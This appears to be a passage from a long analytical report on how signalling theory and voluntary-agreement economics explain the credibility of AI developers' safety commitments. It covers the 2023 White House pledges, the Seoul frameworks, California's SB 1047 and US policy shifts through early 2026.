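Few real acts perfectly separate sincere promisers from insincere ones, but even an imperfect signal should change what observers believe. Suppose a government thinks that 40 out of 100 developers are sincere, and expects 90 per cent of sincere developers and 30 per cent of insincere ones to delay a release. Then 36 sincere developers and 18 insincere ones would delay, so a developer that delays has a probability of 36/54, or about 0.67, of being sincere. For a developer that doesn't delay, the probability is 4/46, or about 0.09.

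This is Bayes' rule, in which the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The government learns nothing from an act that 90 per cent of both groups would perform, however expensive the act is. A second act with the same rates as the delay would raise the probability from 0.67 to 0.86, but only if it were independent evidence. A developer rich enough to afford a delay can probably also afford an audit, so observers who treat the two as independent may become too confident.

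### Sunk costs, tied hands and reputation

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat credible. It can sink costs, for instance by spending money to mobilise troops, which it will not get back whatever happens later. Or it can tie its hands, for instance with a public vow, which does the leader no harm unless they later back down and voters punish them for it. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost.

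Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands (creating a penalty for backing down) or by sinking costs (spending money up front, such as on mobilizing troops). They do better on average by tying their hands, because they suffer the penalty only if they back down. But this creates a greater risk of war, since a leader who can't retreat has to fight if the other side ignores the threat.

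A developer that spends 5 units on a testing laboratory shows that it thought the laboratory was worth the expense, but the spending adds no penalty for ignoring the results later. Suppose the developer also publishes a promise not to release a model that fails its tests, and would lose 8 units in customers and staff if it broke that promise. It will keep the promise when an early release would gain it 6, but break it if a rival's launch raises that gain to 12. Observers therefore need to compare the penalty with the largest gain from breaking the promise that they can foresee, which may be much larger than the present one.

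Audience costs may often be too small to bind a leader. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of international crises and finds evidence consistent with audience costs, but much less evidence that they are usually large enough to do so.

Breaking a promise can carry a larger penalty when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, because the one that breaks it may lose the benefits of trust for years. Suppose trust is worth 3 a year to a developer, and each year of waiting reduces a gain to 0.8 of its value. Trust in all future years is then worth 3 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8), or 12, so the developer would keep a promise that it could gain 10 by breaking. A less patient developer, with a fraction of 0.7, would value future trust at only 7 and would break the promise.

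This calculation assumes that the government would notice the breach and then stop trusting the developer. But much of what a developer does is hidden from the government, and a government that can't replace the developer may keep working with it even after a breach. Mutual dependence gives each side more to lose from ending the relationship, but it can also make a threat to end it less credible.

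A good record isn't always evidence of sincerity. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that a weak party may act tough for a long time to protect a useful reputation, then stop when few dealings remain. An insincere developer could similarly keep many small promises until it had the chance to profit from breaking a large one.

### Reassurance

The governments in Fearon's theory want others to believe that they will fight, whereas a party making a safety promise usually needs others to believe that it won't take advantage of them. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, developed a theory of this second problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

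In Kydd's account, a trustworthy party can reassure a suspicious one by making a concession small enough that a party hoping to cooperate would risk it, but large enough that one planning to exploit the other side would refuse. He used the theory to explain the end of the Cold War. In 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw troops and tanks from Eastern Europe, forces that an expansionist government would have wanted to keep.

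A developer could reassure a defence ministry that fears hold-up by giving it a copy of the model to run during any dispute. The government could agree to pay large damages if it reopens the terms. Each would give up bargaining power, so the steps that make a party trustworthy can also leave it with a worse deal.

### Why audiences read the same act differently

In all these models, the sender and the audience agree on what the sender gives up by an act and who would perform it. Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) examines what happens when they don't. He argued that people tend to fit new information to what they already believe and to see the other side as more unified and deliberate than it is, so they may mistake a blunder or a quarrel between departments for a plan. And because they know their own intentions are peaceful, they assume others know it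 too. If the other side then reacts with alarm, they may take this as hostility and respond in kind.

A developer may regard a restriction on military use as ordinary caution, while a defense ministry sees a private company trying to control its operations. If the developer thinks its own good intentions are obvious, it will interpret the ministry's anger as proof that the restriction was necessary. The ministry can make the same mistake when it says it will obey the law and the developer asks for further assurances.

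Audiences can disagree even if they all reason correctly. The government in the earlier example thinks 40 per cent of developers are sincere. Another observer might start from the same figure but regard a delayed release as good publicity, and so expect 30 per cent of sincere developers and 60 per cent of insincere ones to delay. A delay would raise the government's estimate of the probability that the developer is sincere to 67 per cent and lower the observer's to 25 per cent, and more delays would widen the gap.

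Reactions diverged in this way after Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes. The blog post *darios weird race to the top* (2026) calls OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 theatre, because nothing was at stake, but treats Anthropic's decision as real restraint. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At saw Anthropic's decision as the high point of years of scaremongering to sell AI models. The two writers disagreed about how dangerous the model was, and so about what a sincere company would have done.

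### Signals from AI developers

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to study how developers signal that their work benefits society. The signals include anything others can observe, such as a test score, an agreement to be audited or an omission from a press release, whether or not the company intended it as a signal.

In this approach, a signal means what people have learned to expect from those who send it. Even if employees believe every word of the ethical principles they write for a company, outsiders can't use those principles to predict its behaviour unless its market or internal rules give it a reason to follow them.

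Rosenstock treats sacrifice and difficulty of faking as two ways to solve the same problem. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle can't easily leap as high. Harmless frogs, however, can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor, players who have let a partner down can apologise. Cooperation can survive false apologies if apologies require a sacrifice or are hard to fake, provided the same players meet often enough. The sacrifice must not be too great for honest players, so a safety measure that would bankrupt a careful developer can't help anyone identify careful developers.

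Signals also lose their meaning when people start to reward them. Rosenstock gives the example of a colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. If governments gave contracts to whichever developer scored best on one safety test, developers would have a reason to train their models for that test. Using several different measures makes such training harder. Developers can also mislead without lying, by publicising a good result while omitting a related bad one, or by releasing a claim through academic or government channels where readers expect impartiality.

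The paper is conceptual. It specifies no payoffs for a developer and a regulator and has no data on either, so readers can't use it to determine how expensive an audit should be or how much weight a government should give to a clean one.

#### Four kinds of cost

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, added two kinds of cost to Fearon's. They used a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek and gave examples from AI:

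- *Tied hands.* An example is a public commitment to test and evaluate models.
- *Sunk costs.* An example is the money spent on building a facility for testing AI.
- *Installment costs.* The sender pays later, whatever it does. Long-term verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres are examples.
- *Reducible costs.* The sender pays at the start but can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is an example.

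The brief defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something by backing down. That definition fits tied hands well but not sunk or installment costs, which the sender incurs even if it keeps its promise.

One of the three case studies compares two companies. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in 2023, describing the model's risks and the tests it had undergone. Imbrie and colleagues thought that this had been less successful as a signal of commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They looked more favourably on Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. (Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time.)

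They classed the lost revenue from Anthropic's delay as an installment cost. Amodei later said the delay had lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. This is his own account, given with hindsight. A costly act should be judged by what the sender expected to lose at the time. Before ChatGPT, few people knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did.

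CSET also warns that companies and governments may think about costs differently, and that not every signal is intentional. A ministry may think a company made a huge sacrifice by refusing a contract, because the contract is important to the ministry, while the company hardly notices the loss.

### Four games about restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked whether the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They built a separate game-theoretic model for each of the four kinds of cost.

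In every game, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of size *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A's AI gives A an overwhelming advantage. An attack lowers each side's payoff by *c*. If B waits, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth *g* to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, before subtracting any loss from the signal. It lowers B's payoff by *h*, which is greater than *c*. The table gives A's payoff first.

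| Kind of cost | B attacks | A exploits its advantage | A holds back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | −*c*, −*c* | *g* − *m*, −*h* | 0, 0 | Both types can promise restraint and keep the promise if *m* is at least *g* |
| Sunk costs | −*c* − *m*, −*c* | *g* − *m*, −*h* | −*m*, 0 | The signal can't separate the types |
| Installment costs | −*c*, −*c* | *g* − *m*, −*h* | −*m*, 0 | The signal can't separate the types |
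| Reducible costs | −*c* − *m*, −*c* | *g* − *m*, −*h* | 0, 0 | Both types can promise restraint and keep the promise if *m* is at least *g* |

Suppose *c* is 5 and *g* is 20. A restrained A would spend up to 5 to avoid an attack. An aggressive A would spend up to 25, because it would also get the chance to dominate B. An aggressive state will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained state would, so spending money does not show that A is restrained. The insincere type gains more from being believed here, whereas both types received the same reward for credibility in Spence's example.

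Tied hands, by contrast, make a promise credible through the penalty for breaking it. If A would lose at least 20 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive A does no better by exploiting its advantage than by holding back. Both types therefore make the promise and keep it, and B doesn't attack, although it learns nothing from the promise about which type it faces.

Patell and Guest also considered an aggressive A that loses *r* if it leaves its advantage unused, for instance because it fears B will catch up. Tied hands or reducible costs can then separate the two types if *r* is at least *c* and the penalty is at least *g* + *c*, or 25 in the example. Under those conditions, the aggressive state would rather face an immediate attack than make the promise. Sunk and installment costs still can't separate the types.

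They add two difficulties. First, A's power grows, so a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Second, A's type can change with its leaders. If a restrained A might turn aggressive and exploit its advantage with probability *p*, B should wait only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*h*. If *c* is 5 and *h* is 50, B should attack when that probability is above 10 per cent. Patell and Guest apply this to the promise with tied hands. But a penalty at least as large as *g* would already restrain an aggressive A, so a change of leaders should matter there only if it also raised *g* above the penalty.

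#### From rival states to a developer and its government

Much of this reasoning applies to safety commitments. A developer that plans to cut corners may gain more from a reputation for caution than a careful one would, so an expensive gesture doesn't prove sincerity. A fine that would hurt a company now may be negligible after several years of growth. Elections and changes of management can remove the people who made a promise before they have kept it.

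Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. A developer could deposit money on the same terms and recover it by keeping its commitments. The parties would still have to agree on how much to deposit and who decides whether the developer has broken a commitment.

The games fit less well in other respects. State A escapes almost all punishment once it has its advantage, but a developer still needs customers, electricity and permits, and courts can enforce its contracts. B can only attack or wait, whereas a government can inspect, license or buy from someone else. A signal of a given size is equally burdensome for both types of A, while a delay may be much less burdensome for a developer that needs the time for testing. Sunk costs can therefore distinguish between types of developer, even though they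 fail to distinguish between the two types of A in these games.

The government is in some ways more like State A. It can change the laws that restrict it, and a developer that stays in the country can't easily escape its powers. A developer may therefore have more reason to doubt the government's promises than the government has to doubt the developer's, unless courts or the legislature can make the government keep its promises.

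### Choosing the signal in advance

Sawada and colleagues found that a party can signal while giving up less if it commits itself to a rule before it knows what it will have to reveal. In their model, a defender holds something that a challenger wants, and only the defender knows whether it would fight to keep it. Normally, a defender that would fight has to give up enough to stop one that wouldn't from imitating it. Imitation becomes impossible if the defender fixes in advance which act will go with which level of resolve and can't depart from that rule later, though it remains free to fight or back down. The act then only has to be visible, so the defender can use the least burdensome one available.

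The rule can even reverse the usual meaning of a costly act. If the defender will probably be willing to fight, it saves money by spending only in the less likely case that it is unwilling, so an observer who sees no spending can infer that the defender is willing to fight.

A developer could use the same method. Suppose it expects 80 per cent of its models to pass a safety test and can mark either passes or failures with an act that costs 1. Marking passes would cost an average of 0.8 per model, while marking failures would cost only 0.2. The government could learn the result either way, as long as the developer couldn't omit the mark after a failure.

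Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such a rule. They compare it with the US military's DEFCON levels, which link threat levels to measures planned in advance. A developer's published policy is similar if it specifies which test results will trigger which safeguards. But if the company can rewrite the policy after seeing the results, it has not made the commitment the model requires. Having an outside auditor run the test and publish the result would bring the policy closer to that commitment.

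Whether a defender does better with a spending rule or by tying its hands depends on the audience cost, the penalty it would suffer for backing down. If that penalty is large enough, tying its hands is better for the defender than even the cheapest spending rule. If the penalty is too small to prevent bluffing, the spending rule is better and leads to war less often. A rule fixed in advance may therefore be more useful than a public vow for developers whose customers rarely notice a broken safety promise.

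A statute can bind several parties at once. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. In some cases, minimum safety standards make both companies better off and the system safer, because each can rely on the other to invest. Such companies would have reason to ask for regulation. But a weak standard can lead the first company to invest less, leaving the system less safe than it would be with no rule.

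The table sorts five common acts by the kind of cost they involve. Many involve several kinds, so each entry is a judgement about which matters most.

| Act | Main kind of cost | When it is good evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | None if it is vague; tied hands if it is specific | Outsiders can recognise a breach and punish it | The company can rewrite it at little cost |
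| Outside audit | Installment costs; tied hands if the auditor can publish failures | The auditor chooses the tests and has full access | The company chooses the auditor and the scope |
| Delayed release | Sunk costs, which grow for as long as the delay lasts | A company that didn't need the time would lose more by waiting | The product wasn't ready, or the delay attracts useful publicity |
| Refused contract | Sunk costs; tied hands if the company gives its reasons in public | The company needed the revenue and had few other customers | Other customers reward the refusal |
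| Statute | Tied hands for the government, since repeal takes votes; tied hands for companies, since penalties follow a breach | Courts enforce it against both sides | The minimum is low, or officials can grant exemptions |

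## Voluntary promises under the threat of law, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, governments mostly asked AI developers for promises instead of passing laws. Economists had been studying such arrangements since the 1990s, when environmental agencies were signing voluntary agreements with polluters. The economists reasoned that a company may accept a burden voluntarily because of a regulatory threat, the possibility that refusing will bring a more burdensome law.

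### What a threatened law is worth

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluter a deal and turns to the legislature if the polluter refuses. The polluter should accept if:

voluntary burden ≤ probability of a law × cost of complying with it

Suppose a law would cost a developer 100. The developer should accept a burden of up to 40 if the law has a 0.4 chance of passing, but only up to 10 if the chance is 0.1. (The numbers here and in later examples are illustrative.)

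The government can gain from such a deal too, because the first safety measures are usually the cheapest. Suppose the cost is the square of the amount of safety work, so that the 10 units the law would require cost 100. If the law has a 0.4 probability of passing, developers face an expected cost of 40, which would cover about 6.3 units of voluntary work. The government would get only 4 units on average without a deal. Both sides should therefore prefer any deal between 4 and 6.3 units to waiting for the legislature to decide, and their bargaining strength determines where in that range they settle. With a probability of 0.1, the range is only 1 to 3.2 units.

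The threat of a law works less well on a group of companies than on one. In an earlier version of the paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a deal benefiting both sides always exists when there is only one company. With several, a deal is less likely because each company may hope the others will do enough to prevent the law.

A company can also act before anyone offers it a deal. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled how a company can keep citizens who want a law from campaigning for it. Suppose the law would be worth 60 to the citizens, but campaigning would use up 25, leaving them 35. If the company voluntarily does something worth 40 to them, the law would add only 20, less than the 25 they would use up campaigning, so they don't campaign. They end up 5 better off than if they had campaigned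 and won, and the company avoids a stricter rule. Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic waste when membership of conservation groups, their measure of the threat, went up.

But citizens gain only if they can tell what the company has done. If they think a promise is worth 40 but it delivers only 5, they end up 30 worse off than if they had campaigned.

Even a promise a company keeps can harm the public. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) presents a model in which the probability of a law depends on how hard the regulator pushes for it. When a company acts early, the regulator has less to gain from a law and pushes less. Suppose the developer does 2 units of safety work in advance, at a cost of 4, and the probability of a law falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Refusing a deal would then cost it 100 if the law passed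 and 4 if it didn't, or 23.2 on average. The highest cost it would accept in a deal therefore falls from 40 to 23.2, or from 6.3 units of work to 4.8.

If the regulator can't negotiate and can only seek a law, the result changes and early action leaves the public better off. Early action makes no difference to the public if the regulator can influence how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass.

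Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggested that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition has blocked stronger ones. Observers therefore can't easily tell from an agreement alone whether the companies feared a law or the government knew it couldn't pass one.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

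On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

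In return, the companies got public recognition and an early say in defining responsible conduct. The White House also announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek legislation. It did not promise to forgo regulation if the companies kept their word. Fleckinger and Glachant regard such a promise as the difference between a voluntary agreement and self-regulation. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government.

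The White House said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and take "decisive action to keep Americans safe", which suggests it did not expect goodwill to be enough. OpenAI, by contrast, presented the commitments as practical detail for laws that governments were already considering. A company might say this because it wants good laws or because it wants lenient ones, and the statement alone isn't enough to tell which.

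The commitments also covered fewer models than their titles suggest. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored each of the 16 companies separately, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

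| Commitment | Examples of what earned a point | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Watermarks; tools to detect the company's own content | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | Capabilities, limitations, safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society | Safety research, privacy, protection of children | 55% |
| Share information about risks | Exchanges with other companies and with government | 53% |
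| Attack models to find dangers | Internal and outside testers; coverage of all listed risks | 35% |
| Address society's greatest challenges | Research on climate or cancer; training for workers | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Bounties and prizes | 34% |
| Protect model weights | Secure storage, limited access, detection of insider threats | 17% or 23% |

There are two figures for weight security because the paper gives Palantir's score on this commitment as 0 per cent in the text and 100 per cent in the chart. Weight security has the lowest average with either score, and at least ten companies scored 0 per cent on it.

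The high score for marking AI-generated content is misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. IBM had 53 per cent, most of the others had between 37 and 50, and Apple had 13. The overall average was 53 per cent. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and had all signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company to sign that month, scored 37 per cent. Because the forum's members and the early signatories were almost the same companies, the study can't separate the effect of membership from that of signing early.

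The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Segerson and Miceli's formula would predict roughly this pattern if the threat of law were weak, since companies would then do little beyond what already suited them.

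The scores might also reflect how much companies publish. The companies had promised to disclose what they did only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some commitments were worded so vaguely that Wang and colleagues had to decide what they required. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. They also scored each company only once, so they couldn't measure what the commitments had changed. They suspect the companies in the first group were already doing more of what the commitments covered.

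The clearest failing was in the design of the commitments. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them, and the White House never specified what would count as success. Anthropic published a page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though the page contains only Anthropic's own account.

### Letting governments test the models

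Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 so that governments could check developers' models, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Several developers agreed at the summit to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In a speech a week earlier, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had argued that companies should not mark their own homework. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the companies had little reason to fear a British law if they refused access.

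Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let the British institute test models before release. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published their findings late that year.

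Companies may have agreed to this more for the institutes' expertise than because of the weak threat of law. Few people can tell a developer whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, and some of the necessary knowledge is secret. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark welcomed the US agreement because of the institute's expertise. The institutes needed the companies even more, since they had no other way to examine a model before its release. They could tell a developer about a danger they found, but neither could stop a release, and a company could end the arrangement.

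OpenAI may also have had a political reason. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the US agreement, he said such testing should happen at the national level. That same week, California's legislature passed a bill that would have regulated the company at the state level.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a second international summit, in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a more specific promise. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that defined when a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The law firm Freshfields notes that they were to publish these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

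The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments and offered the companies publicity and a part in shaping international standards. The governments attached no penalty, and each company chose its own thresholds. In public, governments and companies described each other as partners. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher whom governments had chosen at Bletchley Park to lead a scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that formal regulation would have to follow.

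Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a framework. Four more companies joined after the summit, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025). The non-profit METR, which tests AI models, also keeps a list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which shows who had not:

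| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | 10 | IBM, Samsung | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| The 4 that joined later | Magic, Nvidia | None | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework that covered only AI running on its devices. Ten months after the deadline, six of the original 16 companies had not met the one commitment that anyone could easily verify.

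*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks and found the wording often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to three companies: xAI, which has a framework; Mistral, which came last; and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed the Seoul commitments. The grades cover safety practice in general, so they are only indirect evidence about the promises made in Seoul.

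### What if breaking a pledge brought a penalty?

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied pledges that developers could refuse to make but would be punished for breaking. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

Two developers race over many rounds to reach a large prize. Working safely slows a developer down and reduces its payoff in each round. If a developer that skips precautions wins, a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. Developers that finish together share the prize.

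Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that the other costs and benefits hardly matter. If two safe developers earn 50 each per round on average, two unsafe ones earn 75 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two unsafe developers therefore do better than two safe ones as long as the risk of disaster is below a third. When only one is unsafe, it earns 150, multiplied by the same chance, and the safe one gets nothing. Because of this advantage, unsafe work tends to spread whenever the risk is below about 78 per cent. When the risk is between a third and 78 per cent, developers tend to end up working unsafely even though they would earn more if both worked safely.

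One remedy is to punish all unsafe work by slowing down the developer responsible. If punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it discourages unsafe work when the risk is in the middle range. But it also discourages unsafe work when the risk is below a third, where both developers gain from taking it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it only by knowing the risk in advance, which is hard with a new technology.

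Their alternative is to let each developer choose whether to pledge safety. A pledge takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks one is punished. The outcome depends on the risk:

- *Low risk.* Developers that openly refuse to pledge and take risks do best.
- *The lower part of the middle range.* The most successful developers pledge, work safely with others that pledge, and punish cheats. They work unsafely themselves if the other side refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no head start.
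- *Higher risk.* Developers work safely without a pledge.

Pledges therefore reduce unsafe work at moderate risk without suppressing it at low risk. However, some developers still break their pledges if punishing them slows the punisher too much. The results are similar when an institution such as the European Union punishes them instead.

At least two of the frameworks that companies published at the Seoul deadline allow the company to relax its promises if rivals are behaving worse, a condition like the one in the middle range. But no one punishes a company that breaks its Seoul promises, and in the model, a pledge without punishment would do little to deter cheats.

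In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. An AI disaster could also harm people outside the race, who would judge that risk differently.

Han and colleagues also leave out the regulator's own interest. They place the punishing institution outside the race, where it gains nothing from the developers' success and loses nothing by slowing them down. A real government may depend on the company it is supposed to punish. Suppose a developer would gain 30 by breaking a pledge and lose 40 if punished. It should keep the pledge only if it thinks punishment is more than 75 per cent likely. If punishment would delay a system that government agencies are waiting for, the developer may reasonably think it less likely than that. The version in which developers punish each other comes closer to this situation, because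 punishment also harms the punisher.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill, SB 1047, that would have turned some of these promises into law. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

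Wiener said he was asking the large developers to do only what they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national security belonged with the federal government, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted, and that companies could not avoid the bill by moving away because it would apply to any company doing business in the state.

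A company can have honest reasons to oppose a law that requires what it already does. A mistaken law is harder to correct than a mistaken company policy, and each of the fifty states might pass a different law. A company that intends to drop its promise when keeping it becomes expensive also has reason to object, since a law would prevent that.

Anthropic first asked for changes and got several of them. In August the legislature narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm, and dropped a plan for a new state agency. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

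Segerson and Miceli's formula helps explain both responses. If a law would cost a company 100, lobbying that cuts its chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.1 saves the company 30 on average. Amendments that cut the law's cost from 100 to 60 save it 16 on average if the chance stays at 0.4. A stronger threat may therefore lead companies to spend more on fighting or rewriting the law, as well as on safety. Fleckinger and Glachant added such lobbying to their own model, and their main results did not change.

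The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The governor of a state with so much of the industry had more to lose from driving it away than the regulator in Han and colleagues' model, though this does not prove that he acted to protect those companies.

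Wiener responded that the veto left the companies without binding restrictions, and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable and rarely worked out well for the public. Newsom said he would work with the legislature on another bill, so the companies still had some reason to fear a law in California.

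## How promises changed as the US threat weakened, 2025 to February 2026

Newsom's veto delayed a California law for another year, and a federal law became much less likely after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. If developers had made their promises mainly to prevent legislation, Segerson and Miceli's formula implies that those promises should then have shrunk. The same developers also did business in Europe and California, where the threat of legislation weakened less, so the period allows a rough comparison.

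### The turn in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, ending the duty to report large training runs and safety tests. He issued his own order three days later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that the White House called the old requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI action plan, published in July, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI-related money.

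The administration had a serious case against regulation. It believed that if the United States slowed down, China would set the terms for everyone, and that fifty sets of state rules would burden small companies most. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off".

Overriding state AI laws proved harder than revoking an executive order. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. By the end of 2025, a developer could reasonably have thought that a strict federal law was much less likely than a year before, and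 that state laws were more likely.

Voluntary testing continued after US policy changed. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the renamed centre, and the action plan assigned it to evaluate models for national security risks. The companies had agreed to such tests in 2024 mostly for reasons other than fear of a federal law.

### New appeals and new money

In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. Two years later, as Abiri notes, Altman asked senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

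The submissions developers sent to the White House in March 2025, as it prepared the action plan, show the same change. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wrote of strengthening American dominance and warned that an electricity shortage might force developers abroad, but it wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly.

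Abiri calls the reasoning behind such appeals the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this reasoning fails even if winning is the goal, because leads don't last, and points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. But anyone who fears China could take a narrow lead as a reason to hurry. Officials could also learn little from the submissions about who was sincere, because a developer that wanted lighter rules would have raised the Chinese threat whether or not it believed in it.

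Political donations are better evidence of what the donors thought. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The campaign group opposes strict AI regulation, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

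Nobody spends $100 million to defeat laws that have no chance of passing. If strict laws would cost the industry $2 billion, cutting their chance of passing by 5 percentage points would be worth $100 million. (The figures here and in the examples below are illustrative.) The donations also complicate the test, because the developers were helping to weaken the threat whose effect on them the test is meant to measure.

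### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applied to new general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gave developers one way to comply. Developers could refuse the code but still had to comply with the Act, which is the main difference from the White House commitments.

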